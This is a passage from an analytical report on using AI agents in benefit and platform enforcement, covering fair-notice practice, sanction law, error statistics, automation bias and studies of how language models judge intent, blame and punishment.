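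British officials follow a limited version of this sequence when they cut Universal Credit for failings such as a missed appointment. Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025) draws on 119 of these sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry, where a local law centre was helping people to challenge them. Claimants normally get an online request headed "Tell Us Why" and have seven days to answer. Some never saw it, occasionally for the same reason they had missed the appointment, such as a hospital stay or a broken phone. Others wrote only a line or two because a short answer seemed to be enough. When they gave a fuller account later, officials sometimes doubted it. An AI agent that checks a claimant's statements for consistency could easily make the same mistake.

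Claimants also had little idea what to write. The official guidance on what counts as a good reason is 111 pages long and hard for claimants to get. The decision notices the researchers saw did not explain why officials had rejected a reason, so people did not know what else to send.

### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose the agency writes to the laundry worker in August about her March earnings. A bad notice might read:

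> FRAUD ALERT. We have identified undeclared income on your case. Explain within 7 days why you failed to report your full earnings. Reply through your online account only. If you do not reply, we will treat the omission as intentional and stop your benefits.

A better one might read:

> We are checking your food assistance for March. You reported earnings of $1,150, but the enclosed payroll record from the hotel shows $1,420. A computer comparison found the difference, and we do not yet know the reason. How did you work out your figure, and did anyone advise you what to include? If you think the hotel's figure is wrong, you can tell us that too. You can reply online, by post, in person or by phone by September 30, and you can call us if you need an interpreter, help or more time. Your benefit will stay the same while we check. If we do not hear from you, we will try to phone you before we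 decide anything. A caseworker will read your answer, and we may rely on it in later decisions about your case. If we suspect that you gave a wrong figure on purpose, we will tell you before we ask anything more, and explain your right to a hearing.

The first notice gives no month or figures, so she can't check whether it is right. The phrase "why you failed to report" assumes that she broke the rule, so almost any answer would seem to admit it. The notice also treats silence as proof of intent. Michigan's MiDAS system did much the same when it gave people ten days to answer an accusation of fraud that some of them never received.

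The second notice uses an open question because a friendlier one, such as "Did you enter your take-home pay by mistake?", would suggest an excuse to someone who is lying. An open question is harder for someone who reads poorly, which is one reason to offer a phone call. The notice also includes a warning that the agency may use the recipient's answer. Without that warning, the agency could use a gentle question to collect evidence from someone who doesn't know she is under suspicion.

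### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards. A company can also use them when a contract makes them necessary or the person explicitly agrees. In both cases, the person can demand a human reviewer, give their side and contest the decision.

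These limits may still apply even if an employee clicks "approve". In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. In February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

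The EU's Digital Services Act also normally requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes their post or suspends their account. The statement must cover the facts, the rule and any use of automation. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints for at least six months, and they can't decide those complaints by automated means alone.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, when its main rules on this took effect, an organisation can let a machine make most significant decisions alone. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims contain. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a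 suspension would probably still count as solely automated if the official approving it got through hundreds an hour without opening the files.

The Constitution requires American government agencies, but not private platforms, to provide due process, whether an official or a program makes the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The court weighed what the person stood to lose, how far a better procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what that procedure would cost the government.

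Under SNAP's rules, a state must give the accused person at least 30 days' written notice of a disqualification hearing, with the charge and a summary of the evidence. The state can't stop the person's benefit merely because the hearing is pending.

### Penalties that people accepted

A claimant can also give up the chance to be heard by accepting a penalty instead of prosecution. British investigators can offer her this administrative penalty if they think they have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. It is half the overpayment, up to £5,000, and she must also repay the overpayment. Accepting is not an admission of fraud (DWP, 2025), but if she refuses, DWP refers the case to prosecutors. DWP has a separate £50 civil penalty for claimants who were careless or failed to disclose something without a reasonable excuse.

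The department later reviewed the administrative penalties that claimants had accepted and withdrew 128 of the 567 from 2023-24 and 69 of the 272 from 2024-25, or 23% of the total (Dunton, 2026, *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties*). Some cases involved procedural errors. In others, investigators had not fully considered the circumstances, or the evidence was too weak for a realistic prospect of conviction.

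The DWP should never have offered the 197 people a penalty, though they were not necessarily innocent and still have to repay the overpayments. Their agreement did not expose the mistake, and an honest claimant may well pay the £350 minimum to avoid the risk of a trial. SNAP's hearing waivers carry the same danger. The DWP has since retrained its investigators and brought in more independent senior decision-makers. It secured only 68 of these penalties in 2025-26.

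### Reviews and sanctions in practice

Britain's Targeted Case Reviews check benefit claims without accusing the claimant of anything, but they will reach millions of people. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They question whether the Department for Work and Pensions can keep the process fair as it expands, given the failures of similar programmes in other countries. Their interviews can show how a review goes wrong, but not how often. In September 2026 the Welfare Benefits Unit published *Millions Reviewed*, a report on making the reviews fairer, from its project with researchers at York Law School.

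The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, less than the 24% the department had expected. A minister said in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose these claims, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). The AI model the department has since been testing could make staff expect to find something wrong.

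The US Social Security Administration can suspend payments to people who make false statements or hide facts. SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Errors in Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding Process* (2026) examined the cases of 225 people whom staff had referred for a possible sanction between 2017 and 2022, and found errors in 168 of those cases, or 75%. The errors included incorrect notices and benefits that the agency withheld before people's right to appeal had expired. The 75% also includes cases where the agency should have imposed a sanction and didn't, so it is not a rate of wrongful punishment.

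In 62% of the cases, the agency could not adequately document its decision. According to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*, if someone is not receiving benefits when officials approve a sanction, it takes effect whenever she next qualifies, with no time limit. She may therefore have to dispute a decision years later, when nobody recorded the reasons for it.

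### Why reversal rates mislead

Claimants won 31 (86%) of the 36 sanction appeals in the Public Law Project research that had finished by September 2025. In 20 of them, the department conceded before the hearing. This is good evidence that officials made many bad decisions, but it does not mean that 86% of all sanctions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Suppose an agency imposes 10,000 sanctions and 1,000 of them are wrong. If one in five of the wrongly sanctioned people appeals, and one in a hundred of the others does, there are 200 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. A tribunal that decides every case correctly then reverses 69% of the appeals, although only 10% of the sanctions were wrong. The agency might prefer to report that the tribunal overturned 2% of its sanctions, but that would also be misleading, because 800 wrong sanctions still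 stand.

A reversal rate can also understate the error rate. If 4,000 of the 10,000 sanctions are wrong, but only 2% of the people wrongly sanctioned understand the notice well enough to appeal while 3% of the others do, the tribunal reverses 80 of 260 appeals. That gives a reversal rate of 31%, when the true error rate is 40%.

Claimants supported by the law centre also won more often, succeeding in half of their internal reviews, compared with about a tenth for those who applied alone. The two groups may have had different cases, and the researchers point out that people who won alone had less reason to report back. Even so, 14 requests that failed at internal review later succeeded on appeal with the centre's help. An agency that looked only at internal reviews would have counted those 14 sanctions as correct.

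The same caution applies to platforms. According to the European Commission, users in the EU had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions by early 2026, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Few users take a dispute to these bodies, and those who do may have stronger cases than most.

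An overall rate can also hide a tool that performs very badly. According to leaked documents cited by EFF, a digital rights group, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF recommends letting users explain the context of a post and having human moderators decide appeals promptly.

Re-examining a random sample of decisions, including those nobody challenged, gives a better estimate of the error rate, as long as the second official does not know what the first decided.

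### When the reviewer defers to the machine

Human review offers little protection if the reviewer usually agrees with the machine. People tend to defer to an automated suggestion even when there is evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners' overreliance on risk scores is a predictable response to pressure, and that agencies should test how staff use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

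In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the scans when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

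Benefit officials may behave differently. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them wary of algorithms. Even officials who trust an algorithm no more than they trust a human expert may still trust it too much.

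One remedy is to withhold the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded a view. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing people the AI's explanations did, though participants liked them less.

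In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This drawback is probably worth accepting for sanctions, since ignoring a correct flag usually does less harm than punishing an honest person. The caseworker could read the laundry worker's reports, payslip and reply, write down what she thinks happened, and only then see the agent's opinion. If she changed her mind, she would have to name the evidence that persuaded her.

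The DWP goes further and never shows staff the score from its model for benefit advances. That works when a model only selects cases. An agent that finds an altered payslip has to show someone the document, but the agency can still keep the agent's conclusion separate from it.

### Repairing a wrong decision

In the Birmingham and Coventry cases, the median time from sanction to appeal was seven months. Claimants had meanwhile gone to food banks or into debt, and one had pawned a laptop used to look for work. A refund does not undo that, so an agency should keep paying during an appeal if losing the money would cause serious hardship. It should also remove the accusation from its own files and from those of any agency to which it sent a copy.

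The person may also need protection from the process that went wrong. The DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it did not for "Jane", the woman in Bristol whose case Pring describes. It also ignored several of her requests to speak to its welfare team and lost a complaint. By her account, when she rang about the latest review, a member of staff told her she was "getting free money". The independent examiner, who had already told the department to pay her £250 for its wrong advice, recommended another £100. The same day, the department told her there would be no more reviews.

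When software makes a mistake, it has probably affected other people too. Gules-Guctas examined 71 American court dockets in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* and traced wrong decisions to faults in how agencies had translated the law into code. According to Upturn's *How an SSI eligibility system wrongfully terminated benefits*, a US system that automatically ended disability and old-age payments wrongly cut off thousands of people, most of whom struggled to notice the error or appeal successfully. The agency changed the system only after a legal aid group sued in 2018 and settled two years later. If the laundry worker wins because the software misread her payslip, the agency should check every other case with a payslip in the same format and correct any errors without waiting for appeals.

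### Whether hearings are too slow

Most flagged discrepancies don't need a hearing. Suppose an agency has 10,000 a year, and 7,000 of them end with a message and a corrected record, which the agent can handle. Another 2,800 involve a debt, and a caseworker spends half an hour on each. The last 200 could lead to a ban, and each gets a five-hour hearing. The total is 2,400 hours of staff time. A five-hour hearing for every case would take 50,000 hours, which the agency could reasonably say it can't provide.

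The operator should sort cases by how much the person could lose and whether anyone could restore it. A ban from food assistance needs a hearing before it takes effect. The marketplace can take down a listing for a recalled cot immediately and hear the seller afterwards, because a delay could injure a baby and restoring a listing is easy. A candidate's post the day before an election needs a human decision within hours. The size of a debt is a poor guide on its own, since $81 can be a serious loss to a family that is short of food.

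Sorting will put some cases in the wrong group, so even people in the group handled most quickly need a simple way to object. Universal Credit's online accounts have no dedicated function for requesting a reconsideration, the internal review that must come before an appeal. CPAG's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) recommends adding one.

The agency also needs enough staff to read the replies. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended some people's payments during a new round of annual checks. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) attributes the errors to a gap in the law and a backlog that built up because the ministry underestimated the work. An AI agent could send all 10,000 questions overnight, but the operator should release them only as fast as its caseworkers can handle the answers.

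## How well language models judge intent and blame

When the laundry worker replies, an agent could read her answer with the rest of her file and give an opinion on whether she lied and how much she is to blame. Researchers have tested language models on such questions, mostly by comparing their answers about short stories with people's. The models can often identify who deserves more blame, but their answers about how much differ from people's, and many of their verdicts change when only the wording of the story changes.

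### Agreement with people

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, put 7,639 questions to 32 models. In one of their stories, a general orders a practice strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model has to rate each person's responsibility for the workers' injuries and, separately, their blame, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Other questions came from real conflicts that people had described on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

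Two experts in social psychology also answered an initial 8,800 questions without consulting each other, and the researchers kept only the 86.8% on which the experts gave the same answer. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts on 58% of the remaining questions. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would have scored about 38%.

The scoring was strict, since answering "medium" instead of "high" counted as a miss. The researchers also checked whether models ranked the people in a story in the right order. Grok-4.3's answers had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. Most models ranked people better by blame than by responsibility, but they were worse at giving the exact level of blame than of responsibility. An enforcer often needs the exact level. On the Dutch scale of 2016, for example, moving from ordinary fault to gross negligence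 would raise the laundry worker's fine on a $780 overpayment from $390 to $585.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard. Participants in Shen and colleagues' experiments did not clearly distinguish knowing from reckless harm, though the law does, so a model that copied them perfectly would make the same mistake.

Yu and colleagues recorded five factors that psychologists think people use when they assign blame: whether someone acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. These don't quite fit the laundry worker's case. "Intention" refers only to the action, and she typed $1,150 on purpose whether she was lying or had misread the form. "Foreknowledge" covers both people who knew and people who should have known, so it groups a careless claimant with a liar. A model could recognise all five factors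 perfectly and still fail to determine whether she had committed an intentional violation under SNAP's rules.

The researchers tested whether five small open models represent these factors internally. They trained simple programs, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a factor was present in the story. For intention and duty, the probes were close to 90% accurate in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models.

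A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also strengthened or weakened one factor at a time in the model's internal activity and checked whether its answers changed as psychological theory predicts. Altering intention or duty had the predicted effect in all five models when the researchers intervened about 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge influenced judgments of both responsibility and blame in the two Llama models, but only responsibility in the two Qwen models. This is worrying for an enforcer, because whether a claimant deserves blame depends mainly on what she knew. The result may not hold for larger models, since the larger of the 23 open models in the main test generally agreed with the experts more.

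### From blame to punishment

A model can agree with people about responsibility and still disagree about what should follow from it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B's smoking, drinking, drug use or poor diet may have contributed to the illness, while Patient A has no such history. On a five-point scale, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42.

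When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A. Models that answered directly chose Patient A 24.7% of the time, and models that reasoned step by step first did so 9.4% of the time. Most models preferred to decide at random. They also rated the unfairness of deciding based on Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. In their written reasoning, the models usually acknowledged that the patient was responsible and then set this aside for the sake of fairness.

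The models weren't necessarily wrong, since there is no consensus that patients should be denied a kidney because of how they lived. Patient B also broke no rule, whereas SNAP's rules prescribe a ban for an intentional violation. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist if they framed the question in legal terms. If it did, an agent might conclude that a claimant lied and still recommend not penalizing her. An operator could avoid this by asking the agent only to determine what she knew, and leaving the sanction to the rule and a human official.

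The wording of the question also affects the models' answers. The models readily called Patient B responsible, but they were much less likely than people to say that not getting the kidney was the patient's "fault". An agency that wants to know whether the laundry worker understood that the form asked for pay before tax should ask the agent that question rather than whether she was at fault.

In another version, the researchers varied whether Patient B knew about the health risks, did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way to find out. People's answers barely changed. The models assigned far less responsibility and fault to patients who had no easy way to find out, but barely distinguished between those who knew and those who could easily have found out.

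The first of these tendencies would help a claimant who was never told about the rule. The models were similarly lenient towards patients who had received wrong advice, which is encouraging for anyone a caseworker has misled. The second tendency is dangerous where a rule punishes only people who knowingly break it. A claimant who could easily have read the words "before tax" but didn't is careless, but an agent that used its rating of her responsibility to measure her intent might treat her as a fraudster.

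Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that models were harsher than people on a different kind of question. They collected 450 everyday wrongs and asked 871 people how a witness to each would react and how the witness should react. Participants expected close friends and relatives to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%, though they considered most of the acts wrong.

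Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none. The study counted anything from gossip to reporting someone to the authorities as a sanction. When asked what observers should do, the models favoured gossip less and open confrontation more, while people still favoured restraint. The models' predictions differed most from people's in cases involving strangers, although the commercial models did predict inaction more often in those cases. The researchers suggest that training data may contain more moral outrage than everyday tolerance, but they did not test this explanation.

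A benefits official has a duty to act that a passing stranger lacks, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would treat the laundry worker. It is more relevant to a platform that asks a model how its users would want a violation handled, because the model would probably overestimate how much punishment they want. An operator can't assume that a model is generally strict or generally lenient, because the models in these two studies were more lenient than people when they allocated a kidney and harsher when they predicted reactions to bad behaviour.

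### The same facts in different words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how far a verdict depends on presentation. They had another model rewrite 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. The researchers also changed the instructions while leaving the posts alone.

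| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs that did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to sway the model | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so that the model gave free-form advice | 55% |

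Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than running the same text again, but retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of them. Of the changes caused by rewriting, 58% reversed the verdict on whether the narrator was to blame at all. If the same held for benefit cases, an agent could often reach a different conclusion from a caseworker's summary of the laundry worker's letter than from the letter itself.

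The study did not test people on the rewritten posts, and their judgments might also change. Even so, an agency can't defend a sanction that depends on where a programmer put the instructions.

Close cases were the least stable. When a model had first decided that nobody was at fault, rewriting the post changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. Verdicts were also more likely to change after a rewrite if the model had given different answers to the same text. An operator could therefore run each file several times and send the case to a caseworker if the answers differ. The operator could conclude less from matching answers, because GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of the posts but changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the point of view changed.

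Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts still changed. The models agreed with each other least in the cases where they rechecked their conclusions most often. They may have rechecked more because those cases were hard.

### What the accused person says

Some of the added remarks in that study were meant to help the narrator, but one kind had the opposite effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models first said nobody was at fault. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

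Across all the posts, self-justification of this kind raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The effect is small, but it falls on the people who have good reason to say they did nothing wrong. Admitting that other people disapproved raised that share by 4.3 points, which may be reasonable because other people's opinions are a kind of evidence.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) studied longer statements in criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote profiles of defendants and jurors, as well as 500 disputed cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They chose between acquittal and a list of charges that differed partly in the mental state required (*mens rea*), such as intentional or reckless killing. Each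 simulated juror decided the case with and without a statement in which the defendant explained the act, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy.

For most models, the verdict stayed the same in about 70 to 80% of cases. When it did change, 14 of the 20 models chose a more serious charge more often than a lighter one. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 13.7% of cases and more lenient in 7.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient in 15% and harsher in 5.3%. The same plea could help or hurt a defendant depending on which model judged the case.

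It is hard to say which of these changes were mistakes, because Wu chose cases with no clear right answer and some statements may contain a real admission. But some of the jurors' explanations are troubling. A few models, including Grok-4.3, tended to treat remorse as a sign of guilt, while the DeepSeek V4 models tended to reward it. When the laundry worker says "I'm so sorry, I put down what went into my bank account," she admits that the figure was wrong, but not that she knew this in March. An agent would have to distinguish those two claims.

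A match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics influenced more of the models than either remorse or emotional appeal did. This is partly to be expected, because Wu had told the models to play jurors with particular views. An enforcement agent would not normally have a political profile, but an operator might begin its instructions with "You are a tough fraud investigator". It would be sensible to test whether that line changes the verdicts before using it.

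### Anger and bad grammar

Anger makes people more inclined to blame and punish. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether it has the same effect on language models. They induced anger either by instructing the model to take on the emotion or by directly altering its internal activity. Under induced anger, Qwen3-4B, a small model, assigned more severe punishments in short legal stories.

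Other effects that psychologists have found in people did not appear in the model. Anger did not reliably make it rely more on stereotypes. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients, but instructing the model to be angry had no clear effect on how much it gave, and inducing anger by altering its internal activity made it more generous. An "angry" model therefore may not behave like an angry caseworker.

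A furious tip from a neighbour or a complaint full of insults might have a similar effect to deliberately making the agent angry, which an agency is unlikely to do. Tak and colleagues did not test whether such messages have this effect. An operator could reduce the risk by giving the agent only the checkable facts from the message, such as an employer's name.

Spelling and grammar are another possible source of unfairness, since many claimants write in a second language. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) added more and more grammatical errors to 17 sentences describing good or bad deeds. One began as "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" and ended as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." People and models rated how moral each deed was and how grammatical each sentence was.

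Many of the open models rated grammar lower when a sentence's content was immoral. Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. The reverse error would matter more here, but bad grammar did not noticeably lower the models' moral ratings, which followed people's very closely. The commercial models in the study, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rated grammar much as people did.

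This result gives no evidence that models judge second-language writers more harshly, which is mildly reassuring. It doesn't settle the question, because the test sentences made it clear what the person had done. A claimant's broken English might leave it unclear whether she is describing an overtime shift or a payroll mistake. An agent might also take her simple phrasing as a sign of lying, even if it judged the act itself no more harshly.

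Cho and colleagues found a similar confusion in estimates of monetary value, and this one also affected commercial models. When a sentence described an immoral act, models tended to give a lower value to an unrelated object in the background, such as a clock. An agency should therefore calculate overpayments with ordinary software rather than ask a language model to estimate them while it reads about a suspected fraud.

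### Precedent and sympathy

Sympathy can distort human judgment as well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. In some versions he regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation after the war, while in others he ridiculed the court. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or overturning his conviction. His attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the earlier ruling less weight than it deserved.

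GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done in a later round of the original experiment. Other models mostly behaved the same way. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was a better judge, because few people would want law students to replace the judges. Experienced judges may depart from a rule when it leads to a bad result.

Indifference to charm is mostly an advantage in routine enforcement. Such an agent would not excuse a claimant for writing engagingly or punish her for being rude. But it might also have applied the Dutch tax office's strict reading of the childcare law to every parent and demanded €10,000 from the parent who was €200 short. Some facts that arouse sympathy are also legally relevant. Hardship, for example, can justify reducing a SNAP debt, even though it doesn't show whether the claimant lied.

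GPT-4o is an old model, and the experiment used a single case. The main dispute in that case was about what the law required, so the result doesn't show how well a model can establish what someone knew.

### Stories and case files

None of these studies tested the strongest models that the leading developers released in autumn 2026. The table lists some of the newest models each study tested and the material the models had to judge.

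| Study | Models tested | What the models read |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Grok-4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Constructed stories and rewritten Reddit posts |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Stories that state what the patient knew |
| Rai and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Brief descriptions of everyday wrongs |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People's own accounts of their disputes |
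| Wu | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Invented criminal cases with disputed evidence |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B for the result on punishment | Short legal stories |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Single sentences |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o, with other models as a check | An appeal file with agreed facts |

Newer models may well agree with people more often. It is less certain that their verdicts will be more stable, since longer reasoning did not prevent the older models' verdicts from changing. In the kidney study, reasoning brought most models' judgments closer to people's on responsibility, but not on who should get the kidney.

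Judging intent in a benefits office would be harder than in most of these tests, even for a stronger model. The artillery story states that the general was unaware of the workers and that the platoon leader knew about them, so the model only has to decide how much that matters. In the laundry worker's case, the agent has to infer what she believed in March, including whether she misunderstood the form, from her monthly reports, a payslip, her own explanation and perhaps a note of a telephone call.

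Wu's cases come closer to this because their evidence is disputed, but nobody knows what the invented defendants intended, so the study can't show how often a model was right. In lie-detection experiments such as Markowitz and Levine's, the truth is known, but the models had no records to check the statements against. None of these experiments measured how often a model reaches the right answer when it has both the claimant's explanation and the records, which an agency would need to know.

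## Training and testing a model for this work

An agency could run that experiment itself, using complete files whose right answers it already knows. It would first have to teach the model what to decide, by writing the policy into the model's instructions, training it on labelled cases, or rewarding good answers during training. Most operators will probably combine these methods.

### A written policy

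The quickest method is to give the model written guidance along with each file. The agency can change the text in an afternoon when the law changes, and claimants and courts can read it. For the laundry worker's form, the guidance might read:

> Decide whether the claimant knew, when she sent the form, that her figure was false. Report a deliberate violation only if records of her own conduct support it. Her tone, spelling and apologies are not evidence. If a note shows that staff told her to enter this figure, report an agency error. If the records do not settle the question, answer "undetermined" and name the document that would help most. Do not recommend a sanction.

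Even a very capable model needs such guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and that a model rarely has full information about a person's situation or intent. Detailed rules also make a model's answers to similar cases more consistent.

OpenAI adds short examples to its rules, usually a good and a bad response to a hard request near a boundary. An agency should choose its examples the same way. A forged payslip would teach the model little, because it would probably already recognise one as suspicious. It would learn more from two files that differ only in whether the claimant opened the agency's correction before or after she sent her next report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the newest version have such obvious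 answers that they don't help with difficult cases.

### Many rules at once

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that models apply individual rules differently when the whole rulebook is in their instructions. They asked six models whether an AI system's responses in 500 exchanges with users broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. The models checked each response against each rule twice, once with the rule on its own and once with the full set.

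The difference between the two verdicts was statistically significant for 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and the models nearly always found fewer violations when given all the rules together. In one exchange, the system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and told them to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

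The researchers called a verdict inconsistent if it conflicted with the model's own answers about the separate rules. With two rules, 10 to 30% of verdicts were inconsistent, rising to 40 to 80% with all 57. Making the models go through the rules one by one helped three of them and made two worse. Training one model to match its separate answers reduced its inconsistent verdicts from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and the two best rewrites stated which rules took priority and when exceptions applied.

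These results don't show which verdicts were right. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation of any one rule 2% of the time, and these errors are independent. If it checks 57 rules separately, it will report at least one violation in 68% of cases where nobody broke a rule. An agency that switched to separate checks could therefore catch more violations but also accuse many more innocent people. It would be safer to give the agent only the few rules a case concerns, along with their exceptions. For the laundry worker, that means the rule on reporting earnings and the provision on agency error.

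### Charity towards users and towards other people

OpenAI's Model Spec also tells models how to handle unclear intentions. The company rewrote it in October 2026 because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that a model should try to cover every plausible reading of an ambiguous request and ask for clarification when it needs to. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

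An enforcement agent should similarly consider several explanations for the $1,150 and ask the claimant before choosing one. But the Spec is mainly about how a model should treat the people who give it instructions. In the first version, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* in 2024, OpenAI told models to "assume best intentions from the user or developer". The Spec still had a section on assuming best intentions in March 2026. OpenAI illustrated it with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

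This is a sensible default for a chat model. Most users have ordinary reasons for what they ask, a suspicious reply would insult them, and separate safety rules cover the most dangerous requests. The user can also correct the model if it misunderstands. The laundry worker's case is different because the agent has to establish what she knew in March, and she has a reason to misreport it if she lied. If the agent always assumed good intent, it would never find a deliberate violation.

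The claimant may not be the agent's user. If a caseworker writes, "This one looks like fraud, please draft the referral," a model that charitably assumes the caseworker is right will be harsh on the claimant. If the claimant messages the agent herself, she becomes a user, and her excuse might get the benefit of the doubt. An operator can test for this by presenting the same explanation once as the claimant's own message and once as text pasted in by a caseworker, then checking that the agent reaches the same finding.

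One of the Spec's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people a decision affects. That value applies to the claimant, but it can't determine how much evidence an agency needs before concluding that she lied, so the agency has to set that standard itself.

Writing a standard down does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully match its Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of scenarios the company uses to test how closely its models follow the Spec. An agency needs a similar test for its own policy.

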